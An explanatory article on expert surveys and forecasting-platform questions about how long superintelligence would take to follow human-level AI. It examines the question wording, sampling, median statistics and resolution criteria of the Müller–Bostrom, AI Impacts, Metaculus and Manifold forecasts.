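# How long from human-level AI to superintelligence: what surveys and forecasting platforms have found

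## What the gap is and how people are asked about it

People who forecast artificial intelligence usually have two milestones in mind. Human-level AI can do intellectual work about as well as people can, and superintelligence is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The gap is the time between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. Since 2012, researchers have asked experts, amateur forecasters and traders how long it will last.

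Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, so a shorter gap means a faster takeoff. Writers define "fast" and "slow" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days, a moderate one months to years and a slow one decades to centuries, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, called a takeoff of months fast and one of years slow. A five-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition but slow by theirs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. His definition can give a different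 answer from the other two if AI improves rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys it. Stating the gap in months avoids most of this confusion.

The usual reason to expect a short gap is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up research further. Part of this loop is already running. The evaluation group METR studied it from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders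 cannot check much of this.

How far the loop shortens the gap depends on what else limits research. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates AI research from superintelligence, because algorithms may face diminishing returns or hardware and data may hold research back.

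The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, wrote the loop as an equation. Capability *F* runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

where *K* is the lab's computing power, *x* the share that goes to improving AI, and φ(*F*) the speed that the current model lends to research. In Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, quadrupling it doubles research speed (ε = ½), and φ rises tenfold from start to finish. The passage takes 18 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Hold φ at its starting value, which switches the feedback off, and the same equation takes about 30 months. On these assumptions the growth in computing power alone makes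 for a short gap, and the feedback takes off another year.

### Why the length matters

Safety researchers care about the gap because it limits how many times people can build a system at or above human level, test it, and correct its problems in the next one. If each round takes three months, a 28-month gap allows nine rounds, a six-month gap allows two, and a one-week gap allows none.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two further reasons to prefer a long gap. Nobody knows today what form advanced AI will take, so safety work by researchers who can see the actual systems might be several times more valuable than work done now. Public concern would also spread, perhaps bringing hundreds of times as much safety work as before.

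The time people have to learn from failures and try again is at most the length of the gap, and may be much shorter. Carlsmith's essay *On first critical tries in AI alignment* concerns the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Failures before that point leave people able to try again, but it could come early in the gap, well before superintelligence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, both camps accepted that people learn something about safety from weaker systems, but they disagreed about whether enough of it applies to much stronger ones.

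Gan quantified the second problem. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed ceiling in the scenario above, safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 months, almost the whole 18-month passage. If the research is half as productive, the time doubles. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan's figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the scenario is best read as an illustration that the value of extra months depends on how much safety researchers can do in them.

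### Three choices behind every estimate

Anyone who asks about the gap has to choose which event begins it, which event ends it, and what kind of answer to accept. Each choice can change the result greatly.

Surveys and forecasting platforms measure the gap from different starting points. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the gap began when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The later AI Impacts surveys set a stricter bar. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the gap begins with "weak AGI", which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, defined by a short, fixed list of tests. Manifold, a prediction market, has used more than one starting event. In its *AGI When?* market, the event is an AI passing a demanding,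 adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. In a separate market about the gap itself, the starting point is the first month that more users vote yes than no in a poll on whether weak AGI exists, and the poll gives almost no definition of the term.

Questions also differ in what ends the gap. Metaculus has two that start with weak AGI. One ends at the first superintelligent AI and the other at the first superintelligent "oracle", a term that usually means a system that answers questions without acting in the world. The median answer to the first, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), was 29.9 months in July 2025. The median answer to the oracle question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), was 19.1 months in February 2025. Some of the difference may be because different people answered at different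 dates, but a shorter gap for the oracle makes sense because a system that only answers questions should be easier to build.

The same milestone can mark either the start or the end of the gap. Sarma and colleagues list "top-expert-dominating AI", the end point of Gan's model, among the definitions of artificial general intelligence, the usual name for human-level AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts it as a form of superintelligence. So two people could agree about every future event and still report gaps that differ by years.

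| Who asks or estimates | Clock starts | Clock stops | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Probability within 2 years and within 30 years |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | Number of months |
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | First superintelligent oracle | Number of months |
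| Manifold | Most poll voters think weak AGI exists | Most poll voters think weak superintelligence exists | Yes or no: six months or fewer |
| Gan | AI fully automates software engineering | AI dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Number of months |

The last column matters because a probability by a fixed date gives only one point on a person's curve of expectations. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 60 percent chance within thirty could put the even-odds point at three years or at twenty-nine. Asking for a length of time fills in the curve, up to the limit the question's author sets. On Metaculus, the limit for the question about the first superintelligent AI is 600 months, and in July 2025 forecasters put 12.1 percent of their probability beyond it.

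### Surveys, platforms and markets

A survey collects each expert's answer once. The respondents know the technical work, but they lose nothing by being wrong, and small changes of wording can produce very different answers. Sarma and colleagues report that in the survey AI Impacts ran in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't.

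Metaculus users enter a probability for each possible answer and can revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a community prediction and scores users for accuracy once the answer is known. Sarma and colleagues note that this prediction has been well calibrated on resolved questions, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They also warn that success on short, well-specified questions may not transfer to unprecedented events decades away. Metaculus has scheduled its question about the first superintelligent AI to resolve in 2200, so scoring gives users little incentive to forecast the gap accurately.

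On Manifold, people trade shares using play money called mana. A "yes" share pays out if the event happens, so a price of 20 percent of the payout amounts to a 20 percent forecast, and a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. Traders' mana stays locked up until a question resolves, which makes very distant questions unattractive. The gap market pays out based on the opinion of Manifold's own users, so its traders are partly forecasting AI and partly forecasting when other people will change their minds about what to call it.

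No forecast of the gap's length can yet be compared with the actual length, because nobody has built a superintelligence. On Metaculus, the gap has not even begun, since the weak AGI question that marks its start was still open in 2026.

### Medians, ranges and conditions

Five invented respondents are enough to show how the statistics work. Each names a year for human-level AI and a year for superintelligence.

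| Respondent | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
| B | 2035 | 2065 | 30 |
| C | 2040 | 2043 | 3 |
| D | 2050 | 2054 | 4 |
| E | 2060 | 2100 | 40 |

The median is the middle value when the answers are sorted. The sorted answers for the gap are 2, 3, 4, 30 and 40 years, so the median is 4 years. The interquartile range holds the middle half of the answers, here from 3 to 30 years. Forecasters prefer medians to averages because a few extreme answers can change an average a lot. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there was an even chance of human-level AI, the median answer was 2040 and the average was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

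The median gap can't be calculated from the median dates, so anyone who wants it has to ask people for the gap. In this example, the median date is 2040 for human-level AI and 2054 for superintelligence. Those dates are 14 years apart, which is more than three times the median gap and doesn't match any of the five people's answers. This happens because 2040 is C's answer and 2054 is D's. Averages don't have this problem. The average dates are 15.8 years apart, which is also the average gap. Subtracting the median dates can also give a gap that is too small. If A, B and E instead had gaps of 20 years and C and D had gaps of one year, the median gap would be 20 years, but the median dates would be only 11 years apart.

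The ranges in the table show how much people disagree with one another. The Metaculus quartiles, 8.15 and 120 months in July 2025, also reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty, because they come from a distribution that combines the individual forecasts.

Questions about the gap call for a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely or how soon one event is if another happens. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist. This allowed even the 4.1 percent who had answered "never" when asked for the year by which it would have a 50 percent chance of existing to give a view, though they had to imagine that they had been wrong. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that assuming an event also makes whatever tends to accompany it more likely. If human-level AI comes early, research has probably been moving fast, and the same speed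 may shorten the gap. A forecast of the gap "given weak AGI" combines cases where it arrives early with cases where it arrives late.

Adding medians from different Metaculus questions can give an implausible forecast. In 2026, the median date for weak AGI was September 3, 2027, and the median gap from there to superintelligence was 28.1 months, which together give January 2030. But the median date for "general AI", a human-level milestone with harder tests, was November 8, 2030. Superintelligence would then seem to arrive ten months before a machine could pass those tests, which probably few forecasters believe. The sum is unreliable because some 1,800 people had answered the weak AGI question and only 357 the one about the gap, and because medians generally can't be added or subtracted. The median dates for the two human-level milestones are 38 months apart, which is longer than the median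 gap to superintelligence.

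## 2012 to 2016: the first surveys to ask how soon superintelligence would follow

Polls of AI researchers go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence. Several later polls also asked when human-level AI would arrive. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked this too and added a question about how soon superintelligence would follow.

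### Four groups, 170 replies

Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups of people:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often skeptical of claims that progress would be easy;
- participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in December 2012, mostly technical researchers who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence;
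- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and included many Americans.

Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They called this "high-level machine intelligence" because people tended to object to the phrase "human-level". AI Impacts later used the same name for a stricter standard. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

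Respondents were asked to assume that such a machine would exist at some point. They then estimated the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of that machine's arrival, and within thirty years. They chose each probability from a menu in steps of one percentage point.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
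|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference (median) | 43 of 88 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences (median) | 72 of 111 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association (median) | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors (median) | 29 of 100 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone (median) | 170 of 549 | 31% | 10% | 75% |
| Everyone (mean) | | | 19% | 62% |

Of the groups surveyed, the AGI group and the most-cited authors were furthest apart on how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median AGI participant gave a 90% chance that it would follow within thirty years, while the median most-cited author gave 50%. They differed less on when human-level AI would arrive, with the AGI group giving a 50% chance by 2040 and the most-cited authors by 2050.

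The overall median of 75 percent is higher than the medians of three of the four groups because the AGI participants, who gave higher estimates, supplied 42 percent of the replies. The simple average of the four group medians is 64 percent.

For this question, Müller and Bostrom published means only for the whole sample. The two-year mean is almost double the median, so a minority must have given probabilities far above 10 percent. The thirty-year mean is below the median because some people gave very low probabilities even for that period. The thirty-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a very wide spread on a scale of 0 to 100.

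The overall medians, 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty, are close to what a constant chance of about 5 percent a year would give. Two years is a short time, so the 10 percent figure doesn't necessarily count against a fast takeoff. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening in every two-year period has a 79 percent chance of happening within thirty years. By the same calculation, the AGI group's 15 percent implies 91 percent within thirty years, and its actual answer was 90. The most-cited authors' 5 percent implies 54, and their answer was 50. Only the Thessaloniki group is far off, with an answer of 60 percent where the calculation gives 79. Because these are medians, the two figures in a pair may come from different people. Still, they look more like the answers of people who think superintelligence could come in any year than of people who expect an intelligence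 explosion to produce it quickly or not at all.

Short summaries of the survey made the experts sound more certain than they were. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that the top-cited scientists expected it "within the next few decades". Half of those scientists had put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at 50 percent or lower.

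### Who replied and who refused

Critics of the poll objected to its sample. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI. Another 115 had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, so they knew who was asking, and they were much more likely to reply than the other two groups surveyed. The invitation also said that Bostrom would use the results in his coming book on superintelligence, which gave anyone who thought the idea confused a good reason not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part in what he called a biased questionnaire and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided".

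In reply, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not responded, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to take part. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI earlier than that group's mean and median. The third, from the Thessaloniki group, gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI that was nine years earlier than the group's mean but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few to judge with confidence, but said they had found no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later.

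This defense is weak because the other 25 still did not answer, and the people most opposed to the exercise were probably among them. The comparison also covered only dates for human-level AI, not the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The group results are more informative. If enthusiasts were both more likely to reply and more likely to expect a short gap, then groups with weaker ties to the organizers should have given lower probabilities of superintelligence, as the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors did. Their figures of 50 and 55 percent within thirty years are therefore a better guide to what AI researchers thought in 2013 than the headline 75 percent, though they rest on only 55 replies.

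Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged Bostrom's survey data in 2016 with another poll. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked 193 fellows of the main American association for AI research when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that these results agreed with Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of respondents had said it would be more than 25 years before the chance of human-level AI reached 50 percent. They also quoted Bostrom's opinion that the medians in his survey gave too little probability to late dates.

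Etzioni's poll doesn't show how long the fellows expected the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to be. Someone who chose "more than 25 years" might expect superintelligence a week after human-level AI or a century after it. Of the fellows who chose "never", some may doubt that machines will reach human level, and others may think machines will reach it but not surpass it.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

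The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had a more systematic sample. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21 percent) responded in May and June 2016.

Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit self-selection. The survey was confidential and took about 12 minutes, and the invitation did not mention its subject. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, every tenth respondent received $250. The researchers also collected public information about respondents and about 399 authors who had not responded. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). The researchers considered these differences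 small, and neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. They could not check whether the two groups held different opinions about superintelligence. The respondents were not forecasting specialists, and a third of them had previously thought only "a little" or "very little" about when machines might reach human level.

AI Impacts defined HLMI more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. To measure the gap, it asked them to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to estimate the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years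 and within thirty years after HLMI. "Vastly better" meant "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median estimates were a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 50 percent chance that it would follow within thirty. The interquartile range for the two-year estimate was 1 to 25 percent. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, the two-year median was again 10 percent.

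The 2016 medians imply a chance of about 5 percent a year for the first two years and only about 2 percent a year for the next 28. That is closer to what one would expect if an intelligence explosion either happens early or fizzles. But 10 and 50 percent are round numbers that people give when they are unsure, so the pattern may mean little.

#### What random assignment revealed

Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so each median comes from fewer than 352 people. AI Impacts also wrote several versions of the question about when HLMI would arrive and assigned them at random. Some people gave the number of years until a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance, and others gave the chance within 10, 20 or 40 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed. The median answer to the first version was 40 years until a 50 percent chance of HLMI, while the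 median answer to the second was a 30 percent chance within 40 years. Most of the survey's other forecasts were also later when people gave probabilities for fixed periods.

Both this survey and the earlier poll asked about the gap only over fixed periods. If the same effect applies to those questions, both surveys made the gap look longer than if they had asked for its length directly. Neither tested this.

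Another version first asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then when they could replace workers in every occupation, which AI Impacts called full automation of labor (FAOL). When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 90 years for FAOL and 40 for HLMI. These answers seem inconsistent, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

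This inconsistency also affects the gap. Combining all versions of the questions, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061, and of FAOL within 122 years, by 2138. The median answer on the gap was a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, or by about 2091. Together, these answers imply that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would exist 47 years before machines could do every job. Different people answered the two date questions, and adding medians is unreliable, but that hardly accounts for 47 years. More likely, respondents who had just thought about particular jobs imagined slower progress than the others. If the question about the gap had also started with particular jobs, such as surgeon and salesperson, respondents might have given a much longer gap.

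### How the two wordings differ

Both surveys asked about two years and thirty years, but almost everything else in the question changed. The table's last column shows how each change should affect a careful respondent's probability.

| Part of the question | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts, 2016 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Does most professions as well as a typical human | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Higher |
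| Professions that superintelligence must cover | "most" | "all" | Lower |
| Size of its lead | "greatly surpasses" | "vastly better" | Slightly lower, if any |
| Whom it must beat | "every human" | "humans" | Higher |
| Kind of advantage | Performance | "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper" | Higher |

The 2016 survey's stricter starting point matters most. Under the 2012 definition, the first human-level machine might still be bad at a large minority of professions, possibly including AI research. Under the 2016 definition, it already does AI research better and more cheaply than people, so machines can do all the remaining work and the feedback loop can run at full strength from the first day. Less improvement is also needed to reach superintelligence.

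Replacing "most" with "all" has the opposite effect, since a single profession in which machines are not yet vastly better than people is enough to delay superintelligence. The effect is smaller than it looks, though, because HLMI already beats people at everything and only has to widen each lead into a vast one. That may be impossible in some professions if only quality counts. A good bookkeeper, for example, makes few errors, so even a perfect machine could not be vastly more accurate.

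However, the parenthesis in the 2016 wording also accepts a machine that is vastly cheaper than human workers. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, AI Impacts said computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. Three decades at that rate would make the same machine 8,000 times cheaper to run, and even a quarter as many halvings in cost would make it about nine times cheaper. Since HLMI already costs less than human workers, a literal reader who expected hardware to keep improving should have been nearly certain of superintelligence within thirty years, but the median respondent said 50 percent. Either respondents expected hardware to stop getting cheaper, or most of them ignored the parenthesis and pictured a far more capable machine.

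The change from "every human" to "humans" also makes the test easier. A machine might be far better than the average surgeon and only a little better than the best one. (The form that respondents filled in for the first poll had "any human" where the published paper has "every human", but most readers would take the two to mean the same.)

On balance, the new wording should have produced higher probabilities, but the thirty-year median fell from 75 to 50 percent, probably because different kinds of people answered. NIPS and ICML authors are much more like the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, whose medians were already 55 and 50 percent, than like people at an AGI conference. The 2016 respondents gave the same thirty-year median as the most-cited authors and a slightly higher two-year median. So the two surveys provide no good evidence that between 2013 and 2016 AI researchers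 came to expect a longer gap.

Respondents may also have paid little attention to definitions. Walsh's survey used nearly the same loose definition of human-level AI as the first poll. Grace and colleagues report that its median date for even odds was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among their own respondents. The looser definition sets an easier milestone, which should come earlier, but Walsh's respondents predicted a slightly later date. Rewriting the definition seems to have mattered much less than asking about surgeons first.

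### Two companion questions

AI Impacts added two questions that took a different approach to takeoff. One again assumed HLMI and asked for the chance that machine intelligence would then make technology improve dramatically faster worldwide, for example ten times faster. The median answers were 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. Grace and colleagues give an interquartile range of 5 to 50 percent for the two-year answer.

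Both medians are well above those for superintelligence, which makes sense. If machines can do every task for less than a human wage, companies can run millions of them as researchers, and technological progress could speed up greatly before any single machine is vastly better than a person.

The thirty-year answers are harder to reconcile. If the tenfold speedup begins ten years after HLMI, the next twenty years would bring as much progress as two centuries at the old rate. It would be strange if AI did not become vastly better or cheaper. People who expect the speedup but doubt that superintelligence will follow must think that the speedup will come late in the period, or that AI will improve much less than other technology. Or they may not have compared their answers. Some never saw both questions, because the questions were assigned at random.

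The other question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion in two steps. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could then make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct":

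| Rating | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Exactly half thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, so the median falls on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". AI Impacts' report on the next round, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives slightly different figures for 2016, with 25 percent at "quite unlikely" and 22 percent at "about even". That one-point change puts the median respondent in the "about even" group.

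The blog Slate Star Codex split the middle group in two and estimated that about 40 percent of AI researchers found the argument more likely than not. It then described them as believing that AI would suddenly become vastly more intelligent than humans, but the argument was only that the loop "could" speed up technological progress. The question about superintelligence measures belief in vastly better machines, and the median probability given for two years was 10 percent.

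The question also combines two claims. Few people would deny that AI systems working around the clock would speed up AI research, but a tenfold acceleration of all technology within five years is a much bolder prediction. Someone who was sure of the first claim but doubted the second had no obvious answer to choose, so the responses are a poor measure of how many researchers in 2016 believed in the feedback loop.

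## 2020 to 2022: Metaculus asks for the gap in months

The surveys of researchers covered only periods of two and thirty years. In May 2020 Matthew Barnett, a Metaculus user, opened question 4123, which let forecasters give a probability distribution over the number of months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent oracle. At the end of 2021 another user, casens, opened question 9062, which replaced the oracle with a superintelligent AI.

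| | Question 4123 | Question 9062 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Matthew Barnett | casens |
| Opened | May 5, 2020 | December 30, 2021 |
| Clock starts | Weak AGI | Weak AGI |
| Clock stops | First superintelligent oracle | First superintelligent AI |
| Shortest gap on the scale | One day | One day |
| Longest gap on the scale | 360 months | 600 months |
| Closes to forecasts | 2200 | 2150 |
| Scheduled resolution | 2300 | 2200 |

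### Where the clock stops

In question 9062, a superintelligent AI is one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The examples include professional e-sports, physical sports, cooking, psychotherapy, original art, software design and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI may do the work itself or design other systems to do it, such as one robot that plays football and another that performs brain surgery. Because nobody could check every human task, casens added that an AI qualifies if it can already do any given task or can learn to within seven days, with internet access and about as much computing power as other AIs of its time. Media and historical consensus determines when such a system exists.

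This definition covers a very wide range of tasks, but it doesn't require the AI to be much better than people at any of them. A machine that only equals the best surgeon, the best chemist and the best footballer would qualify, whereas AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The end point of question 9062 is much closer to HLMI, the starting point of the AI Impacts gap. It is stricter than HLMI because it compares the AI with the best humans, but looser because it ignores cost.

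The two gaps hardly overlap. Question 9062 covers roughly the time from weak AGI to HLMI, and the surveys cover the time from HLMI to something far beyond it. Someone could consistently expect the first to last thirty months and the second thirty years. A shorter median on Metaculus than in the surveys is therefore little evidence that amateur forecasters expect a faster takeoff than AI researchers.

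Barnett's oracle can presumably be superintelligent without doing physical tasks such as playing football or cooking dinner, so slow progress in robotics, or in any task that takes sustained action in the world, would not cause a delay.

In September 2024, the median forecast on Haifisch's Metaculus question, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, was 77 percent, from 149 forecasters. That is low if a general superintelligence counts as an oracle, since it can answer questions too and an oracle could then never come second. Some forecasters may have expected both to arrive together. Others may have taken "oracle" to mean a system that *only* answers questions, which developers might never build if they go straight to systems that act. Someone who reads the word that way could reasonably forecast a longer gap for the oracle than for the more capable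 system.

### Where it starts

The clock for both questions starts with the weak AGI question, which Anthony opened on January 18, 2020. A single system has to pass four tests:

- a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- Winograd schemas, with a score of at least 90 percent. These are sentences in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big";
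- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, with a score at the 75th percentile or better. The system must work from images of the pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the system must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls.

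The rules describe all of this as easy for a typical college-educated person. They also require the system to be "unified", so four separate programs behind one interface would not count. Matuschak, who writes about software for thinking and learning, quotes the clause, which requires that the system be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game.

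Metaculus has a stricter question about general AI, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records most of its criteria as they stood in February 2026. The criteria only have to be achievable by "at least some humans".

| | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text-only Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics | 90 percent average on a question set covering many academic and professional subjects |
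| Acting | Exploring a video game | Directing a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
| Programming | None | Interview-level programming problems |

A system could pass all four weak AGI tests and still be far from HLMI. It would not have to write a working program, carry out a project lasting weeks, learn a job from colleagues, handle a physical object or be cheaper than a person. Scoring at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics is some way from doing an engineer's work. Judged by ability alone, the gap in the Metaculus question should therefore start well before the gap in the AI Impacts surveys. It should also start before the gap in Müller and Bostrom's poll, which was measured from the point when machines could do most human professions.

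In his essay *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Metaculus expected superintelligence "very shortly after human-level intelligence". If he was relying on either of these two questions, "human-level intelligence" means an AI that scores well on the SAT, chats convincingly and has some skill at an Atari game.

In practice, though, the count of months may start late, because two of the conditions have little to do with how capable a system is. One is the limit on SAT exams in the training data. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader guessed that every current language model had seen SAT questions in training and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The other is the video game. Matuschak thought that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could pass the first three tests if specially tuned, but that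 it ran too slowly to play in real time. Developers have little commercial reason to fix either problem.

If nobody bothers to show that a system meets the weak AGI criteria, that question could stay open after AI has passed well beyond the intended level. The measured gap would then shrink for reasons unrelated to takeoff, and could become negative. Even a superintelligence would fail the third test as written if it had read every printed SAT exam. Another Metaculus question, about when world economic output will first jump by 25 percent, lets forecasters place the jump before or after AGI. But the scales for the two gap questions start at one day after weak AGI, so forecasters can only record a superintelligence that arrives first as "less than a day", the same category as an intelligence explosion that takes a few hours.

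### Is a list of tests good enough?

Critics of the Metaculus questions object that no list of tasks like this defines general intelligence. They argue that training a system for a few known tasks is much easier than building one that can handle unfamiliar ones, so the first system to pass may be good at little else. They object to the general AI list for the same reason, saying that assembling a model car, answering multiple-choice questions and solving programming problems don't require an AI to generalize beyond its training.

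Defenders reply that the tests are deliberately varied and that one system has to pass them all without special training for each. A program that can chat, read a page of geometry, explore a game and explain what it is doing can probably do much more. GPT-4 is some evidence for this. It came close to passing most of the weak AGI list, though nobody designed it for the list, and it was also useful for thousands of other things. Matuschak already considered it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought Metaculus had set a higher bar. People who disagree this much about what AGI means could never settle a question that simply asked when it will arrive.

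The practical argument for a list of criteria is that someone eventually has to declare the question resolved. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform needs concrete criteria that people can verify, and that writing them necessarily narrows the target. Some markets on Manifold rely on judgment instead. The creator of the market on weak AGI by 2025 told traders that expert consensus, not Metaculus's strict criteria, would decide the outcome. Another market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76 percent, but it will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so its price is partly a forecast of the creator's opinion.

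Manifold's market on the gap relies on monthly polls of users. Its description criticizes other markets for using arbitrary criteria chosen by one person. But when the market opened, a third of the users who voted already believed that weak AGI existed, and the description projected that most would believe it by February 2025. At the time, Metaculus users still expected to wait years for a system that passed Anthony's four tests.

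The list is the better choice for marking the start of the gap, as long as nobody mistakes meeting it for reaching human-level AI. Its weakness is its detailed conditions about exam papers and hours of play. The question would be no harder to resolve without them.

The same defense doesn't work for the end of the gap. Nobody can test an AI on every human task, so question 9062 depends on the consensus of journalists and historians. A journalist might declare superintelligence when an AI wins a Nobel Prize for its makers, and a historian might wait until robots beat professional footballers. Those dates could be years apart, as long as the gap many forecasters expect. So although the question defines the start of the gap precisely, a forecast of "30 months" is less exact than it looks.

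### How a forecast works

Forecasters on these questions draw a probability curve along an axis that runs from one day to thirty or fifty years. The axis is logarithmic, so the step from one month to ten takes as much room as the step from ten months to a hundred. On a linear axis of 600 months, everything under a month would fit in the first 0.2 percent, which is too little room to draw a fast takeoff.

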